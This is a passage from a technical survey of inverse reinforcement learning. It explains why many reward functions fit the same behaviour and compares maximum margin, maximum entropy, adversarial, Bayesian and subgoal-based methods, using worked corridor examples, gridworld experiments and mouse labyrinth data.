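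The experiments used simulated agents in random 14-by-14 grids with seven rewarded squares. Some agents were optimal, while others were short-sighted, tempted by nearby rewards, or over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them. Each also had a noisy version. The researchers scored each method by computing an optimal plan for the reward it had inferred and measuring how much of the maximum true reward that plan collected.

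| Assumption about the agent | Average score |
|---|---|
| It is optimal | 67.0% |
| It is Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
| Its goals in some tasks are known | 89.5% |
| It is close to optimal | 86.4% |
| None, with planner and reward learned together | 2.6% |

The last row is about what we would expect from the impossibility argument. If no assumption constrains the planner, a method can fit the behaviour and still learn almost nothing about the reward.

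Learning the planner lowered the score, because the neural network that represented it planned only approximately. Replacing the network with an exact planner raised the score for an optimal agent from 86.9% to 98.1%. The exact planner, with no correction for bias, also scored 96% or more on most of the biased agents, but only 8.7% on an unbiased agent that acted noisily. An inferred reward scores well as long as it gets the best square right, so the high scores are less impressive than they look. An observer interested in subgoals needs to get the other squares right too.

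Knowing some of the agent's goals helps a great deal, but the observer still has to establish what those goals are in the tasks used to learn the planner. The language model in Arghal and colleagues' grids had instructions to reach the goal square, and it still picked up useless keys. An observer who took the instructions to be the model's goal would call this a planning error, though another might call it a second goal. Shah and colleagues also concede that people may have different biases in different tasks, in which case the learned planner would not apply to other tasks. The other assumption, that the agent is near-optimal, rules out the agent that dreads the exit, but it also makes the observer slow to conclude that an agent is bad at something.

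### What each planner makes of a mistake

Most IRL methods don't learn the planner. They assume one, and the choice largely determines what they make of the detour.

An optimal planner makes no mistakes, so the agent must have had a reason to visit K, such as a large enough bonus for the key.

A Boltzmann-rational planner allows for errors. Suppose it applies the exponential rule to ordinary action values with λ = 1. At cell 3, an agent that wants only the exit goes up about 9% of the time, and one that also gets a bonus of 2 for the key does so about 37% of the time. A single detour therefore favours the hypothesis that the agent gets the bonus by a factor of only about four, but ten detours in ten visits favour it by a factor of more than a million.

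That calculation treats each error as independent. An agent that habitually tries every side cell would also make ten detours out of ten, and the observer would become almost certain of a desire that the agent didn't have. Human errors are often systematic in this way. Shah and colleagues give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. An observer who assumes random errors can't tell whether the student underestimated the work or wanted to finish late. An observer who wrongly assumes that the student overvalues immediate pleasures may do worse, by concluding that the student enjoys the long nights of writing for their own sake, when they were only a means of getting the paper submitted.

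*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) places the agent's errors in its planning instead of its actions. The agent searches ahead for promising states, judging each by the distance travelled to reach it plus a rough estimate of the distance left to the goal. The search is partly random and stops after a limited number of states. The agent then carries out the partial plan, and searches again when the plan runs out or something unexpected happens. An agent of this kind that wanted only the exit might make a single bad plan after a short search, walk to K, then search again and come back out.

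Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS) uses this planner to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour. It keeps many guesses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan. When a new observation arrives, it extends any plan that has run out and gives more weight to the guesses that fit the observation. From time to time it drops the weakest guesses and revises others, and the revisions can bring back a goal it had dropped too early.

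When agents made mistakes, SIPS inferred their goals much as people do. Eight people watched ten trajectories, six of them suboptimal or failed, in mazes where agents used keys to reach one of three gems. Their average judgments correlated at 0.89 with those of SIPS and at 0.51 with those of an IRL method that assumed a Boltzmann-rational planner. In one maze, the agent doubled back to fetch a second key, which it needed only for the blue gem. SIPS and the people both switched to the blue gem. The other method kept favouring the yellow one, because a Boltzmann-rational agent is quite likely to undo its own moves.

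The accuracy results are more mixed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested SIPS on four kinds of task. Three-quarters of the way through a trajectory, it ranked the true goal first in 67% to 91% of cases, depending on the task. A Boltzmann-based method scored higher on all four, at 80% to 100%, but only because it was given the trajectories in advance, which is impossible while the agent is still acting. When it wasn't given them, its accuracy in the gem mazes was no better than chance, even after sampling 250,000 states, while SIPS visited about 2,100. However, the suboptimal trajectories in this test came from SIPS's own model of the agent. When five people supplied the trajectories for two of the tasks, SIPS's accuracy was 79% and 73%.

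Armstrong and Mindermann's argument also applies to SIPS. The researchers gave SIPS a list of three to twenty possible goals for each task, and "avoid the blue gem" was not on it.

### What a slightly wrong planner can do

No observer will have exactly the right model of the agent's planner, so it matters which errors the inference can tolerate. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works this out for the standard planners. Assuming that the agent is optimal leaves no room for error. If the observer assumes Boltzmann-rationality and needs only a reward with the right optimal policies, the inference works for any agent that sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often. If the reward must also rank all the other policies correctly, the observer can be wrong only about the noise level. The same holds for the entropy-regularised planner.

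None of the three tolerates a wrong discount factor. In that paper, Skalse and Abate required an exact match and presumed that a nearly right discount factor would give a nearly right reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, then proved that this is not guaranteed. They measured the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where the rewards rank all policies in the same order, to 1, where the orders are opposite. Any error in the discount factor, however small, can put the inferred reward about 0.5 from the true one, which is roughly the distance between unrelated rewards.

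Potential shaping causes this. Suppose that the corridor agent discounts by 0.9 and wants only the exit, and that the observer assumes an optimal planner with a discount factor of 0.91. The observer could infer the exit reward plus shaping with a potential of 1,000 at cell 3, in the middle of the corridor. Entering cell 3 then adds 910 to the reward, leaving it subtracts 1,000, and each step of staying there subtracts 90. These amounts cancel at a discount factor of 0.91, so the inferred reward fits the behaviour perfectly. They don't cancel at 0.9, so the error of 0.01 changes which plan is best under that reward. The best plan from cell 4 is now to enter cell 3 and stay there forever, which is worth 910 − 0.9 × 900 = 100, while going to the exit is worth 9.

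This is a worst case. An IRL method need not choose a potential of 1,000, and one that preferred small or sparse rewards would not. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards might avoid the problem, as long as the true reward is still among them. Their theorem shows that an accurate model of the planner is not enough without something else to limit the shaping.

Small errors in the policy can cause similar problems. If an agent cares very little about anything, its choices are almost random, and reversing its reward barely changes them. Skalse and Abate show that setting a minimum size for the reward doesn't solve this, because a reward can be large due to shaping while the part that affects behaviour is tiny.

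Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more hopeful. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, they identify assumptions under which the error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the human, and they test their theory on control tasks with simulated and human data. Skalse and Abate object that this analysis assumes a single best-fitting reward, which IRL data rarely provide. They also object to comparing rewards by the ordinary distance between two lists of numbers, because rewards that rank policies in opposite orders can be very close by that measure. The result is therefore most relevant to an observer who has already removed the ambiguity about the reward in some other way.

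*Human irrationality* (2021) compared many models of biased planning in experiments. According to Skalse and Abate's summary, it confirmed that a wrong model can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that a better model reduces them. The study also gives an example in which a bias helps the observer. A rational person avoids a hole whichever of two nearby rewards is larger, so their behaviour doesn't show which they prefer. An overoptimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which reveals their preference.

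### False beliefs and different desires

So far we have assumed that the agent knows how the corridor works. If it can be wrong about that, its beliefs are a third unknown for the observer. Suppose someone removes the key from K before the walk. The agent goes up, finds nothing, comes back and leaves by the exit. It may have wanted the key and believed it was still there, or it may have wanted to look inside K.

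A difference in the agent's belief can exactly offset a difference in its reward. Suppose the agent believes with probability q that the key is in K, and picking it up would earn a bonus of b. The agent then makes the detour if the expected bonus, qb, is more than the 1.539 it loses by making the detour. An agent that is certain of finding the key and values it at 2 behaves the same as one that gives it a 10% chance and values it at 20. Even an observer who could measure exactly how much more the agent values going up would learn only the product qb.

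A false belief can also make a means look like an end. If the agent wants only the exit but wrongly believes that it needs the key to get out, it will fetch the key every time. An observer who assumes that the agent knows the exit is open will infer that the agent wants the key for its own sake.

Skalse and Abate's theorem about transition probabilities applies to an agent with false beliefs, because it plans with the wrong probabilities. As with the discount factor, any error can be enough. They describe a grid where the floor may or may not be slippery. If it isn't, the agent moves where it intends. If it is, choosing "right" leads right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. Suppose the agent plans as if the floor were slippery. A reward of 1 for any of those three moves makes it choose "right". So does a reward of −1 for moving straight right and 2 for either diagonal, since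 the average is also 1. On a floor that isn't slippery, the first reward favours going right and the second penalises it.

Economists and IRL researchers usually deal with this by assumption. According to Rawat and Rust, both fields infer preferences by assuming that people choose rationally given what they believe their actions will lead to. The observer then has to know or assume those beliefs.

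Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker hand in which an observer can't infer a player's desires from her action without knowing her beliefs. Alice has a full house, which only one unlikely hand would beat, but Bob has been betting confidently. She calls. If she wants money, she has judged from her cards that Bob's hand is probably weaker. If she is attracted to Bob and wants to flatter him by letting him win, she has judged from his confidence that his hand is stronger. The two rewards are exact opposites, and both explain the call. Watching Alice play when she knows Bob's cards would help, but the observer would still need normative assumptions about her. Examining her mental procedure might also help, since one version estimates her chances from the cards and the other from Bob's manner. But the observer would first have to work out which part of the procedure represented the cards and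 which represented Bob.

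## Fitting one reward function to behaviour

Infinitely many reward functions fit the behaviour, so most IRL methods add a rule to choose one. This rule often influences the answer more than the behaviour does.

### The widest margin

Take again the corridor agent that always goes straight to the exit and stays there, with a reward that depends only on its cell. From the many rewards that fit, Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, chose the one that makes the observed actions better than the alternatives by the widest margin. They limited rewards to a fixed range, say −1 to 1, and maximised

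Σ [Q(s, observed action) − Q(s, best other action)] − c Σ |R(s)|, summing over states.

The second sum is a penalty that favours rewards with many zeros, and the observer chooses its weight, c.

In the corridor, most of the first sum cancels, leaving 0.9 × (V(5) − V(1) + V(3) − V(K)). Cell 5 adds no margin of its own, because walking into a wall there is as good as staying. In terms of the rewards, the sum is approximately

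3.82 R(5) − 0.58 R(4) − 0.64 R(3) − 0.81 R(2) − 0.90 R(1) − 0.90 R(K).

With no penalty, the best reward function is 1 at the exit and −1 in every other cell. With a penalty c between 0.9 and 3.82, it is 1 at the exit and 0 elsewhere, and with a larger c it is 0 everywhere. The behaviour is the same in all three cases, so the exit-only reward comes from the penalty.

Maximum margin planning (Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, 2006) compares whole paths. The demonstrated path must earn more reward than every alternative, by a larger margin if the alternative is very different. In lecture slides on robot learning, Oh writes this as minimising the squared length of the reward weight vector, plus a penalty for each demonstration that misses its margin. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) argue that the method has serious drawbacks when no reward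 function makes the demonstrations both optimal and clearly better than every alternative. This often happens when the agent makes mistakes.

### Matching features

*Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, θ · f(s). A feature is a number describing a state, such as whether the agent is in K or how fast a car is going. The expected return of any policy is then θ multiplied by the policy's expected feature totals. If a learner's totals match the agent's, they earn the same expected return whatever θ is.

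Abbeel and Ng's algorithm repeatedly finds the weights that best separate the agent's totals from those of the policies it has computed so far, then computes an optimal policy for those weights. It stops when the remaining gap is small, at which point some mixture of its policies has nearly the same totals as the agent.

This is a good way to imitate someone without knowing what they want, but for the same reason it reveals little about their goals. Ziebart and colleagues add that the policy is ambiguous too. If the agent visits K on three walks out of ten, a learner could match that by choosing at random on each walk or by following a fixed schedule.

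### Maximum entropy

Ziebart and colleagues kept the feature totals and removed this second ambiguity. Among all the probability distributions over paths that match the agent's totals, they chose the one with the highest entropy, so that it expresses no preference among paths beyond what the totals require. When moves always work, this distribution is

P(path) = exp(θ · f_path) / Z(θ),

where f_path is the path's feature total and Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ · f_path) over all the paths the model allows. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and the probability of a path rises exponentially with its reward.

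Fitting the model means finding the θ that makes the observed paths most probable. The average log-likelihood of the observed paths is θ · f_observed − log Z(θ), where f_observed is their average feature total. Its gradient is

f_observed − Σ P(path) f_path,

or the observed feature counts minus the counts that the model expects. If the agent visits K more often than the model expects, the weight on K goes up.

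For example, suppose the model allows two six-move walks from cell 1. One goes straight to the exit and waits there, and the other goes through K. The only feature is whether the walk visits K, and the agent visits it on three walks out of ten. At θ = 0 the model's probability of a visit is 0.5, so the gradient is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. The weight θ falls until that probability is 0.3, at θ = log(3/7), or about −0.85, so the agent appears to dislike K.

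Now let the model allow two more six-move walks, which pause on the way to the exit. An indifferent agent would visit K only a quarter of the time, so the same data give a weight of about +0.25, and the agent appears to like K. The sign of the answer depends on which paths the modeller includes. (If the agent had visited K on all ten walks, the gradient would be positive for every θ, and the weight would grow forever unless a penalty stopped it.)

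Listing every path is impossible in a large environment, because their number grows exponentially with their length. Ziebart and colleagues instead compute the expected counts by working through the states:

1. Choose starting weights, and compute the average feature counts of the observed paths.
2. Work backwards from the end of the walk. Give every state a total of 1 at the end. At each earlier step, an action's total is the exponential of the current state's reward multiplied by the expected total of the next state, and a state's total is the sum over its actions.
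3. Divide each action's total by its state's total to get the probability of that action.
4. Work forwards from the starting state with these probabilities to find how often the model expects to visit each state.
5. Convert the visits into expected feature counts, subtract them from the observed counts, and move the weights a little in that direction. Go back to step 2, and stop when the counts match.

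When every move has its intended result, the likelihood has no lower peaks where the procedure can get stuck. For random transitions, the 2008 method uses an approximation that assumes the randomness has little effect on behaviour. A later version, maximum causal entropy IRL, replaces this approximation with the entropy-regularised agent described earlier. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called it the most popular formulation of IRL.

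The reward is still not unique. If every state-action pair has its own weight, the gradient has no component in any shaping direction. Plain gradient ascent from zero therefore ends at the best-fitting reward with the smallest sum of squared weights, provided a finite best fit exists. Starting from different weights can lead to a different reward that fits equally well.

### Adversarial training

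Steps 2 and 4 need the transition probabilities and a manageable number of states. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this requirement by training a policy and a classifier against each other. The classifier receives single moves, some by the agent and some by the current policy, and estimates the probability that a move is the agent's:

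D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s)), where f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The method reports g as the reward, while h is meant to absorb any shaping. Training alternates between improving the classifier and improving the policy. The policy's reward for a move is log D − log(1 − D), which equals f − log π(a | s). The −log π term acts as the entropy bonus.

If training succeeds completely, the classifier can do no better than guess, so D is ½ everywhere and f equals log π(a | s) for the agent's own policy. Kang points out that f then contains no new information, because an observer could get the same numbers by counting how often the agent takes each action. The important question is whether there is only one way to divide f into g and h.

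Kang proves that g equals the true reward up to a constant under four conditions. The reward must depend only on the state, each action must have only one possible outcome, the states must be linked as described earlier, and training must reach the exact optimum. The corridor meets the second and third conditions. If the true reward includes a penalty for the effort of each move, it no longer depends only on the state, and g can't represent it. Random transitions cause a further problem because f then varies with where the agent lands, while log π(a | s) does not.

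Fu and colleagues report that their method greatly outperformed earlier ones when the dynamics changed after training. This is evidence that g can transfer in their test environments, but it doesn't extend Kang's guarantee to environments that violate its conditions.

### A Bayesian update in the corridor

Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, returns a probability for every candidate reward. The observer multiplies each reward's prior probability by the probability of the observed actions under that reward, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Ramachandran and Amir assumed a Boltzmann-rational agent without the entropy bonuses.

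A simpler model of the agent can be worked through by hand. Suppose the agent has one goal, which is to be in cell 3, 4, 5 or K, and the observer starts by giving each a probability of 1/4. In every cell, the agent makes the move that serves its goal with probability 0.9 and each of the other four moves with probability 0.025. Once it has reached its goal, the move that serves the goal is to stay. For the walk 1, 2, 3, K, 3, 4, 5, the probabilities are as follows.

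| After the move | Goal 3 | Goal 4 | Goal 5 | Goal K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 → 2 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 2 → 3 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 3 → K | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.923 |
| K → 3 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 3 → 4 | 0.014 | 0.486 | 0.486 | 0.014 |
| 4 → 5 | 0.001 | 0.027 | 0.972 | 0.001 |

The first two moves are equally likely under all four goals, so they don't change the probabilities. At cell 3, the best move depends on the goal. Going up has probability 0.9 if the goal is K and 0.025 otherwise, so the probability of K rises to 0.9/(0.9 + 3 × 0.025), or about 0.92. If the observer had stopped watching at cell 3 each time, even a thousand more walks from cell 1 would not have distinguished the goals.

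The agent's next move, out of K, restores the tie exactly. An agent that wanted to be in K would have stayed, so leaving is as improbable under goal K as entering was under the others. By the end of the walk, the exit has a probability of 97% and K less than 0.1%. The calculation assumes a single goal for the whole walk, so it has to treat the detour as a mistake. It could not infer "fetch the key, then leave" because that was not one of the candidate goals.

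The prior matters most when there is little data. If the observer had given K a probability of 1% and divided the rest equally, the move up would have raised that probability to only 27%.

Ziebart and colleagues criticise the action model in Bayesian IRL for a different reason, which is that it can give equally good routes different probabilities. In their example, three equally good routes lead from A to B. One leaves A by its own road, and the other two share a road before they split. Under the action model, the agent chooses one turn at a time, so it takes the separate road half the time and each of the other routes a quarter of the time. The maximum entropy model gives each route a probability of one third. The uneven split would be wrong for drivers who compare whole routes but accurate for drivers who decide at each junction.

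### The whole set, or its centre

*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) shows that a uniform prior over rewards favours some policies over others. Suppose a very patient agent can stay where it is or move permanently to a second cell, where either of two actions lets it remain. If the rewards for these three ways of staying put are drawn independently from the same uniform distribution, each is equally likely to be the highest. Moving is therefore optimal with probability two-thirds before any behaviour is observed.

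Lazzati and Metelli study how to choose a policy for a new environment when several rewards still fit the observed behaviour. Their survey of earlier methods describes picking any one of these rewards as too optimistic. Planning for the worst reward in this feasible set can be too cautious and is generally hard to compute. They instead choose the policy with the best average return over a bounded part of the set. Because a policy's return is linear in the reward, this is the same as planning with the average reward, or centroid. They derive formulas for the centroid under priors that treat all policies evenly.

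A cruder average shows what a centre can look like. It gives equal weight to every state-only reward that assigns each cell a value from 0 to 10 and fits the behaviour of the agent that always goes straight to the exit.

| Rule | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | K | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widest margin, no penalty | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Widest margin, penalty of 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
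| Average of the set | −1.52 | −1.33 | −0.71 | −2.29 | −0.57 | 0.86 |

Under the average, K is the worst place in the corridor, but the behaviour shows only that K is worth no more than cell 3. The average is a sensible hedge for someone who has to act, but it would be a mistake to report it as showing that the agent dislikes K.

Reporting the whole set avoids this problem. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) describes the set with linear inequalities and extends this description to several imperfect agents with the same true reward. The user states how far each agent might fall short of optimal, and the method keeps only the rewards under which every agent stays within its limit. Adding an agent can shrink the set but never enlarge it, as long as the stated limits are right. A constant reward is always in the set, and a solver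 may return it unless the user rules it out.

When they need a single reward function, Kim and colleagues choose the one under which the agents' average return most exceeds that of a worse baseline policy. For a corridor agent that starts in cell 1 and a baseline that moves at random, this rule puts all the reward on staying at the exit.

Kim and colleagues tested the method on 20-by-20 grids with 20 portals, where each simulated agent knew about only one portal. They measured how far the policy that was optimal under the true reward fell short of the best return under the inferred reward. As the number of agents rose from 1 to 20, this gap fell from 0.389 to 0.043, while for a maximum entropy method it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550. They explain that maximum likelihood tends to reward whatever the agents did often, including their shared mistakes. Their own method, however, relied on a stated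 limit for each agent's shortfall, which a real observer may not know. A constant reward would also have a gap of zero, so this measure is informative only because the method's selection rule excludes constant rewards.

### What more data converges to

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove the same convergence rate for the weighted parameter error and for the excess error in the predicted distribution of trajectories. They measure the excess error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models assign to the same data. The proof doesn't require the agent to visit every state. They also show that no method can improve on this rate for the weighted parameter error by more than logarithmic factors when moves always work and the model is correct.

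When transitions are random, maximum likelihood and the usual min-max method, which searches for the reward that makes the agent's behaviour least suboptimal, agree given unlimited data but can differ on a finite sample. Maximum likelihood may then have several local optima. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open whether any entropy-regularised method can be both statistically optimal and practical to compute.

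To estimate the reward itself, the user has to specify which reward in the feasible set to estimate. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, first estimate the policy, then start from the log-policy reward and add the shaping that minimises the average squared reward over the states and actions the agent visits. Exactly one reward achieves this minimum. They prove that their estimate converges to it, at a rate close to the best possible for a family of rewards with the shaping held fixed.

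The rate depends heavily on the number of dimensions, d, and on the smoothness of the action values, β. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the squared error shrinks like N^(−2β/(d + 2β)) after N observations. With β = 1 and d = 10, halving the squared error takes about 64 times as much data.

Belomestny and colleagues say that they are selecting one representative reward and that the ambiguity remains. The reward they select can be quite unlike the true one. Least squares implies that, in every cell, the average reward for the agent's actions is γ times the average reward for the actions that brought it there. Suppose the true reward is 1 at the exit and 0 elsewhere. Actions at the exit then have an average reward of 1, but the actions that lead there average at most 1, so with γ = 0.9 the two sides can't be equal. Adding a constant c to every reward doesn't help. Cell 1 can be entered only from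 cells 1 and 2, where the reward would be c, so c would have to equal 0.9c and therefore be zero. The estimator therefore never converges to the exit-only reward, even up to a constant, however long the observer watches.

### Checking a fit

The most common check is to fit a model to some of the behaviour and measure how well it predicts the rest. Ziebart and colleagues did this with GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They described routes by 22 features of roads and turns and fitted models to a fifth of the usable trips. They then predicted the routes of the other 7,403 trips from their start and end points.

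| Model | Average share of distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |
| Action model from Bayesian IRL, lowest-cost route | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Fastest route, nothing learned | 72.4% | 43.1% |

The differences are statistically significant but small. Assuming that drivers take the fastest route does almost as well as inferring their preferences, and two models with different accounts of how people choose are about one percentage point apart. Likelihood is more sensitive because it scores all the probabilities, not just the top guess. On average, the maximum entropy model made the drivers' routes about 2.9 times as probable as the action model did, although the paper's text and table are inconsistent about whether this figure is for training trips or withheld ones.

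A poor score on withheld behaviour is strong evidence that something is wrong with the reward, the planner or the features, but a good score is only weak evidence for the reward. Every reward in the feasible set produces the same policy and so gets the same score. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that copying a policy by maximum likelihood, with no reward in the model, is equivalent to min-max IRL with log-policy rewards. Anyone who has trained a good imitator can therefore take the logarithm of its action probabilities and present the result as a reward that explains the behaviour perfectly.

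Value difference measures how much true return an agent loses by following the best policy for the inferred reward. It is the score that Shah and colleagues used, expressed as a loss. The tester has to know the true reward to calculate it, so it works mainly in simulations. Like that score, it ignores any error in the inferred reward that doesn't change the chosen policy. In the corridor, for example, a reward of 1 at the exit and −1 elsewhere scores as well as the exit-only reward.

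Transfer to changed dynamics is harder, because rewards that agree in the original environment can disagree in the new one. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) study how errors carry over in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Estimating the reward in the first environment and then planning with it in the second passes estimation errors directly into the plan. Solving both problems together cancels the leading part of that error, and they report that tests in a simulator of sepsis treatment support the theory.

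With unlimited data, though, both approaches arrive at the same answer, which depends on a normalisation, such as an anchor action. If the normalisation is false for the agent, better estimation only brings the observer closer to the wrong prediction. Observing the agent in the new environment can expose the error only if the rival rewards imply different behaviour there. Moving the key to above cell 2 would help to show whether the agent wants it, but no new position would show whether the agent's goal is to get the key or to have it, because the two equivalent rewards described earlier lead to the same behaviour wherever the key is.

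## Dividing behaviour into subgoals

The Bayesian calculation for the corridor allowed only one goal for the whole walk. Several research groups have built methods that fit more than one reward function to the same trajectory and infer which one applied at each move. The observer must then also infer how many reward functions there are and when the agent switched between them.

### One point reward for each group of moves

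*Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Michini and How, 2012) defines each subgoal as a single state g, with a constant positive reward in g and zero reward everywhere else. An agent heading for g chooses actions by the Boltzmann (softmax) rule, with probabilities proportional to exp(αQ(s, a)), where Q is the optimal action value for that subgoal's reward and α expresses how much the observer trusts the agent to choose well. Assuming point rewards rules out potential shaping, because a shaped point reward is no longer a point reward.

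The method sorts the observed moves into groups and gives each group a subgoal. It assigns moves to groups using a probability distribution called the Chinese restaurant process, so the observer doesn't have to set the number of groups. Move number i joins an existing group with probability n/(i − 1 + η), where n is the number of moves already in that group, and starts a new group with probability η/(i − 1 + η). A smaller η favours fewer groups.

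There are far too many possible groupings to check them all, so Michini and How draw samples, changing one unknown at a time:

1. For each group, draw a new subgoal. Its chance is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of the group's moves under it.
2. For each move, draw a new group. Its chance is proportional to the restaurant probability times the probability of the move under that group's subgoal.
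3. Repeat many times. The groupings and subgoals that come up most often are the most probable ones.

To save computation, Michini and How consider only states that the agent visited. This assumes that the agent eventually reached all of its subgoals. If someone had locked K and the agent had turned back at cell 3, the method could not have identified K as a subgoal.

Michini and How tested the method on 20-by-20 grids. In one test, the simulated agent went to three subgoals in turn. The method found all three cells, although some of the more ambiguous moves still had no settled subgoal after 100 rounds. In another, the agent left its starting cell, visited three others and came back. Three single-reward methods failed to reproduce this loop, while the new method found all four subgoals. They note that a single reward could have explained the loop if it had included "temporal elements".

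### A mistake or a change of goal

The corridor walk is 36 times as probable if the agent changed goals partway through as it is if the agent wanted the exit all along. In the previous section, the agent made the move that served its goal with probability 0.9 and each other move with probability 0.025. If it wanted K for the first three moves and the exit for the last three, every move served the agent's current goal, and the walk has probability 0.9⁶. If it wanted the exit all along, the third move was a slip, and the walk has probability 0.9⁵ × 0.025. The ratio of the two probabilities is 0.9/0.025 = 36.

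But an observer who can insert a change of goal wherever it helps can explain almost any walk, so the prior has to count against each change. Suppose that between moves the agent changes its goal with probability 0.05, picking one of the three other goals at random. The walk has five gaps between moves. Keeping the same goal throughout has probability 0.95⁵, while keeping K for three moves and then changing to the exit has probability 0.95⁴ × 0.05/3. If the observer thinks the agent equally likely to start with either goal, the posterior odds are

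36 × (0.05/3) / 0.95 ≈ 0.63,

so the slip is somewhat more probable. With a switching probability of 0.2, the odds become 36 × (0.2/3) / 0.8 = 3 in favour of the change of goal. The two explanations are equally probable when the switching probability is 1/13. Nothing in this one walk shows whether the agent changes its mind more or less often than that.

Other sequences of goals are possible too. If we include them all, the probability that the agent wanted K when it made the third move is 39% if the switching probability is 0.05 and 72% if it is 0.2.

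The Chinese restaurant process penalises changes differently. With η = 1, the probability of a grouping is proportional to the product of (n − 1)! over its groups, where n is the number of moves in each group. One group of six moves gets 5! = 120, groups of five and one get 4! = 24, and two groups of three get 2! × 2! = 4. Adding K as a second subgoal divides the probability by a further four, since K is one of four candidates. The table gives the resulting odds against the explanation in which the agent wanted the exit throughout and slipped once.

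| Explanation | Restaurant process, η = 1 | Switching probability 0.05 | Switching probability 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| K for three moves, then the exit | 0.3 | 0.63 | 3 |
| The exit, then K for one move, then the exit again | 1.8 | 0.01 | 0.25 |

The Chinese restaurant process makes the second explanation six times as probable as the first, and more probable than a slip. It assigns a single stray move its own subgoal because its probabilities depend on how many moves are in each group, not on when they happened.

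Šošić, Rueckert and colleagues (2018), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling*, identified this as a central fault of the method. Without the order of events, it is hard to tell noise from a real change of aim. Ignoring order also makes the model's predictions worse. If three of the six moves belong to K and three to the exit, the model gives the next move a 3/7 chance of serving K wherever the agent is, even if the agent is in cell 4 and already has the key.

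Their repair replaces the restaurant process with a distance-dependent version. Each move links to itself or to one other move, with a probability that falls as the time between them grows, and moves joined by a chain of links share a subgoal. Moves close together in time therefore tend to share one. A second version links states instead of moves, and measures distance by the number of steps between them. It gives each state one subgoal, which suits an agent whose aims don't change. If the state is only the cell, this version can't explain why the corridor agent went up from cell 3 on one visit and right on the next, except by treating one of those moves as a mistake.

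### False subgoals at walls and corners

Šošić and colleagues found another fault in the original softmax formula. In one of their examples, an agent moves straight up through an open grid where moves sometimes go in the wrong direction. Its goal is probably somewhere ahead, but the formula gives high probability to cells along the top edge and in the corners, including some well off to the side.

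This happens because the softmax formula depends on the size of the action values as well as their order. An agent whose goal is in a corner can expect to collect its reward often, since a stray move there may bump into a wall and leave it in place. Larger rewards mean larger differences between action values, so the formula assigns a higher probability to the best action. The same upward moves are therefore stronger evidence for a goal in the corner than for one in an open cell.

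Nearby goals get a similar advantage, even in the corridor. From cell 1, going right is the best move whether the goal is cell 3 or cell 5. Staying put instead lowers the return by 0.81 if the goal is cell 3 and by 0.656 if it is cell 5. With α = 1, the softmax therefore gives the move right a probability of 0.36 under the first goal and 0.33 under the second. A single step to the right then counts as evidence for the nearer goal, although it is the best move for both.

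Šošić and colleagues rescale the action values in each state before applying the formula:

Q_scaled(s, a) = (Q(s, a) − lowest Q in s) / (highest Q in s − lowest Q in s).

After rescaling, the best action in a state always scores 1 and the worst 0, so both goals assign the same probability to moving right. Multiplying the reward by a positive number or adding a constant to it doesn't change the probabilities. However, rescaling also makes the worst action in a state just as likely when it ruins the agent's plan as when it hardly matters.

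To test the methods on real data, the researchers guided a robot arm by hand through eight tasks. They then divided the recordings into segments themselves and marked a subgoal for each segment. On average, the repaired method's typical error in locating the current subgoal was more than 70% lower than the original method's. In most tasks it was about 1 cm, the width of one grid square. Errors were largest near changes of subgoal, where the researchers concede that their labels are somewhat subjective.

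### Mice in a labyrinth

Researchers have mostly compared later methods on recordings of mice. Ten thirsty mice and ten that had enough water moved freely in the dark for seven hours through a branching labyrinth with 127 nodes. At each node, a mouse could go left, go right, reverse or stay. For the thirsty group, one end node had water, which a mouse could collect at most once every 90 seconds.

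Ashwood, Jha and Pillow, in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior* (2022), assumed that a mouse's motives change gradually, as thirst gives way to tiredness. Their reward is a weighted sum of a few maps of the labyrinth:

r(s, t) = b₁(t) u₁(s) + b₂(t) u₂(s) + …

Each map u gives every node a value, and each weight b changes over time in small random steps. The fitting procedure alternates between improving the maps and improving the weights, holding the other fixed each time.

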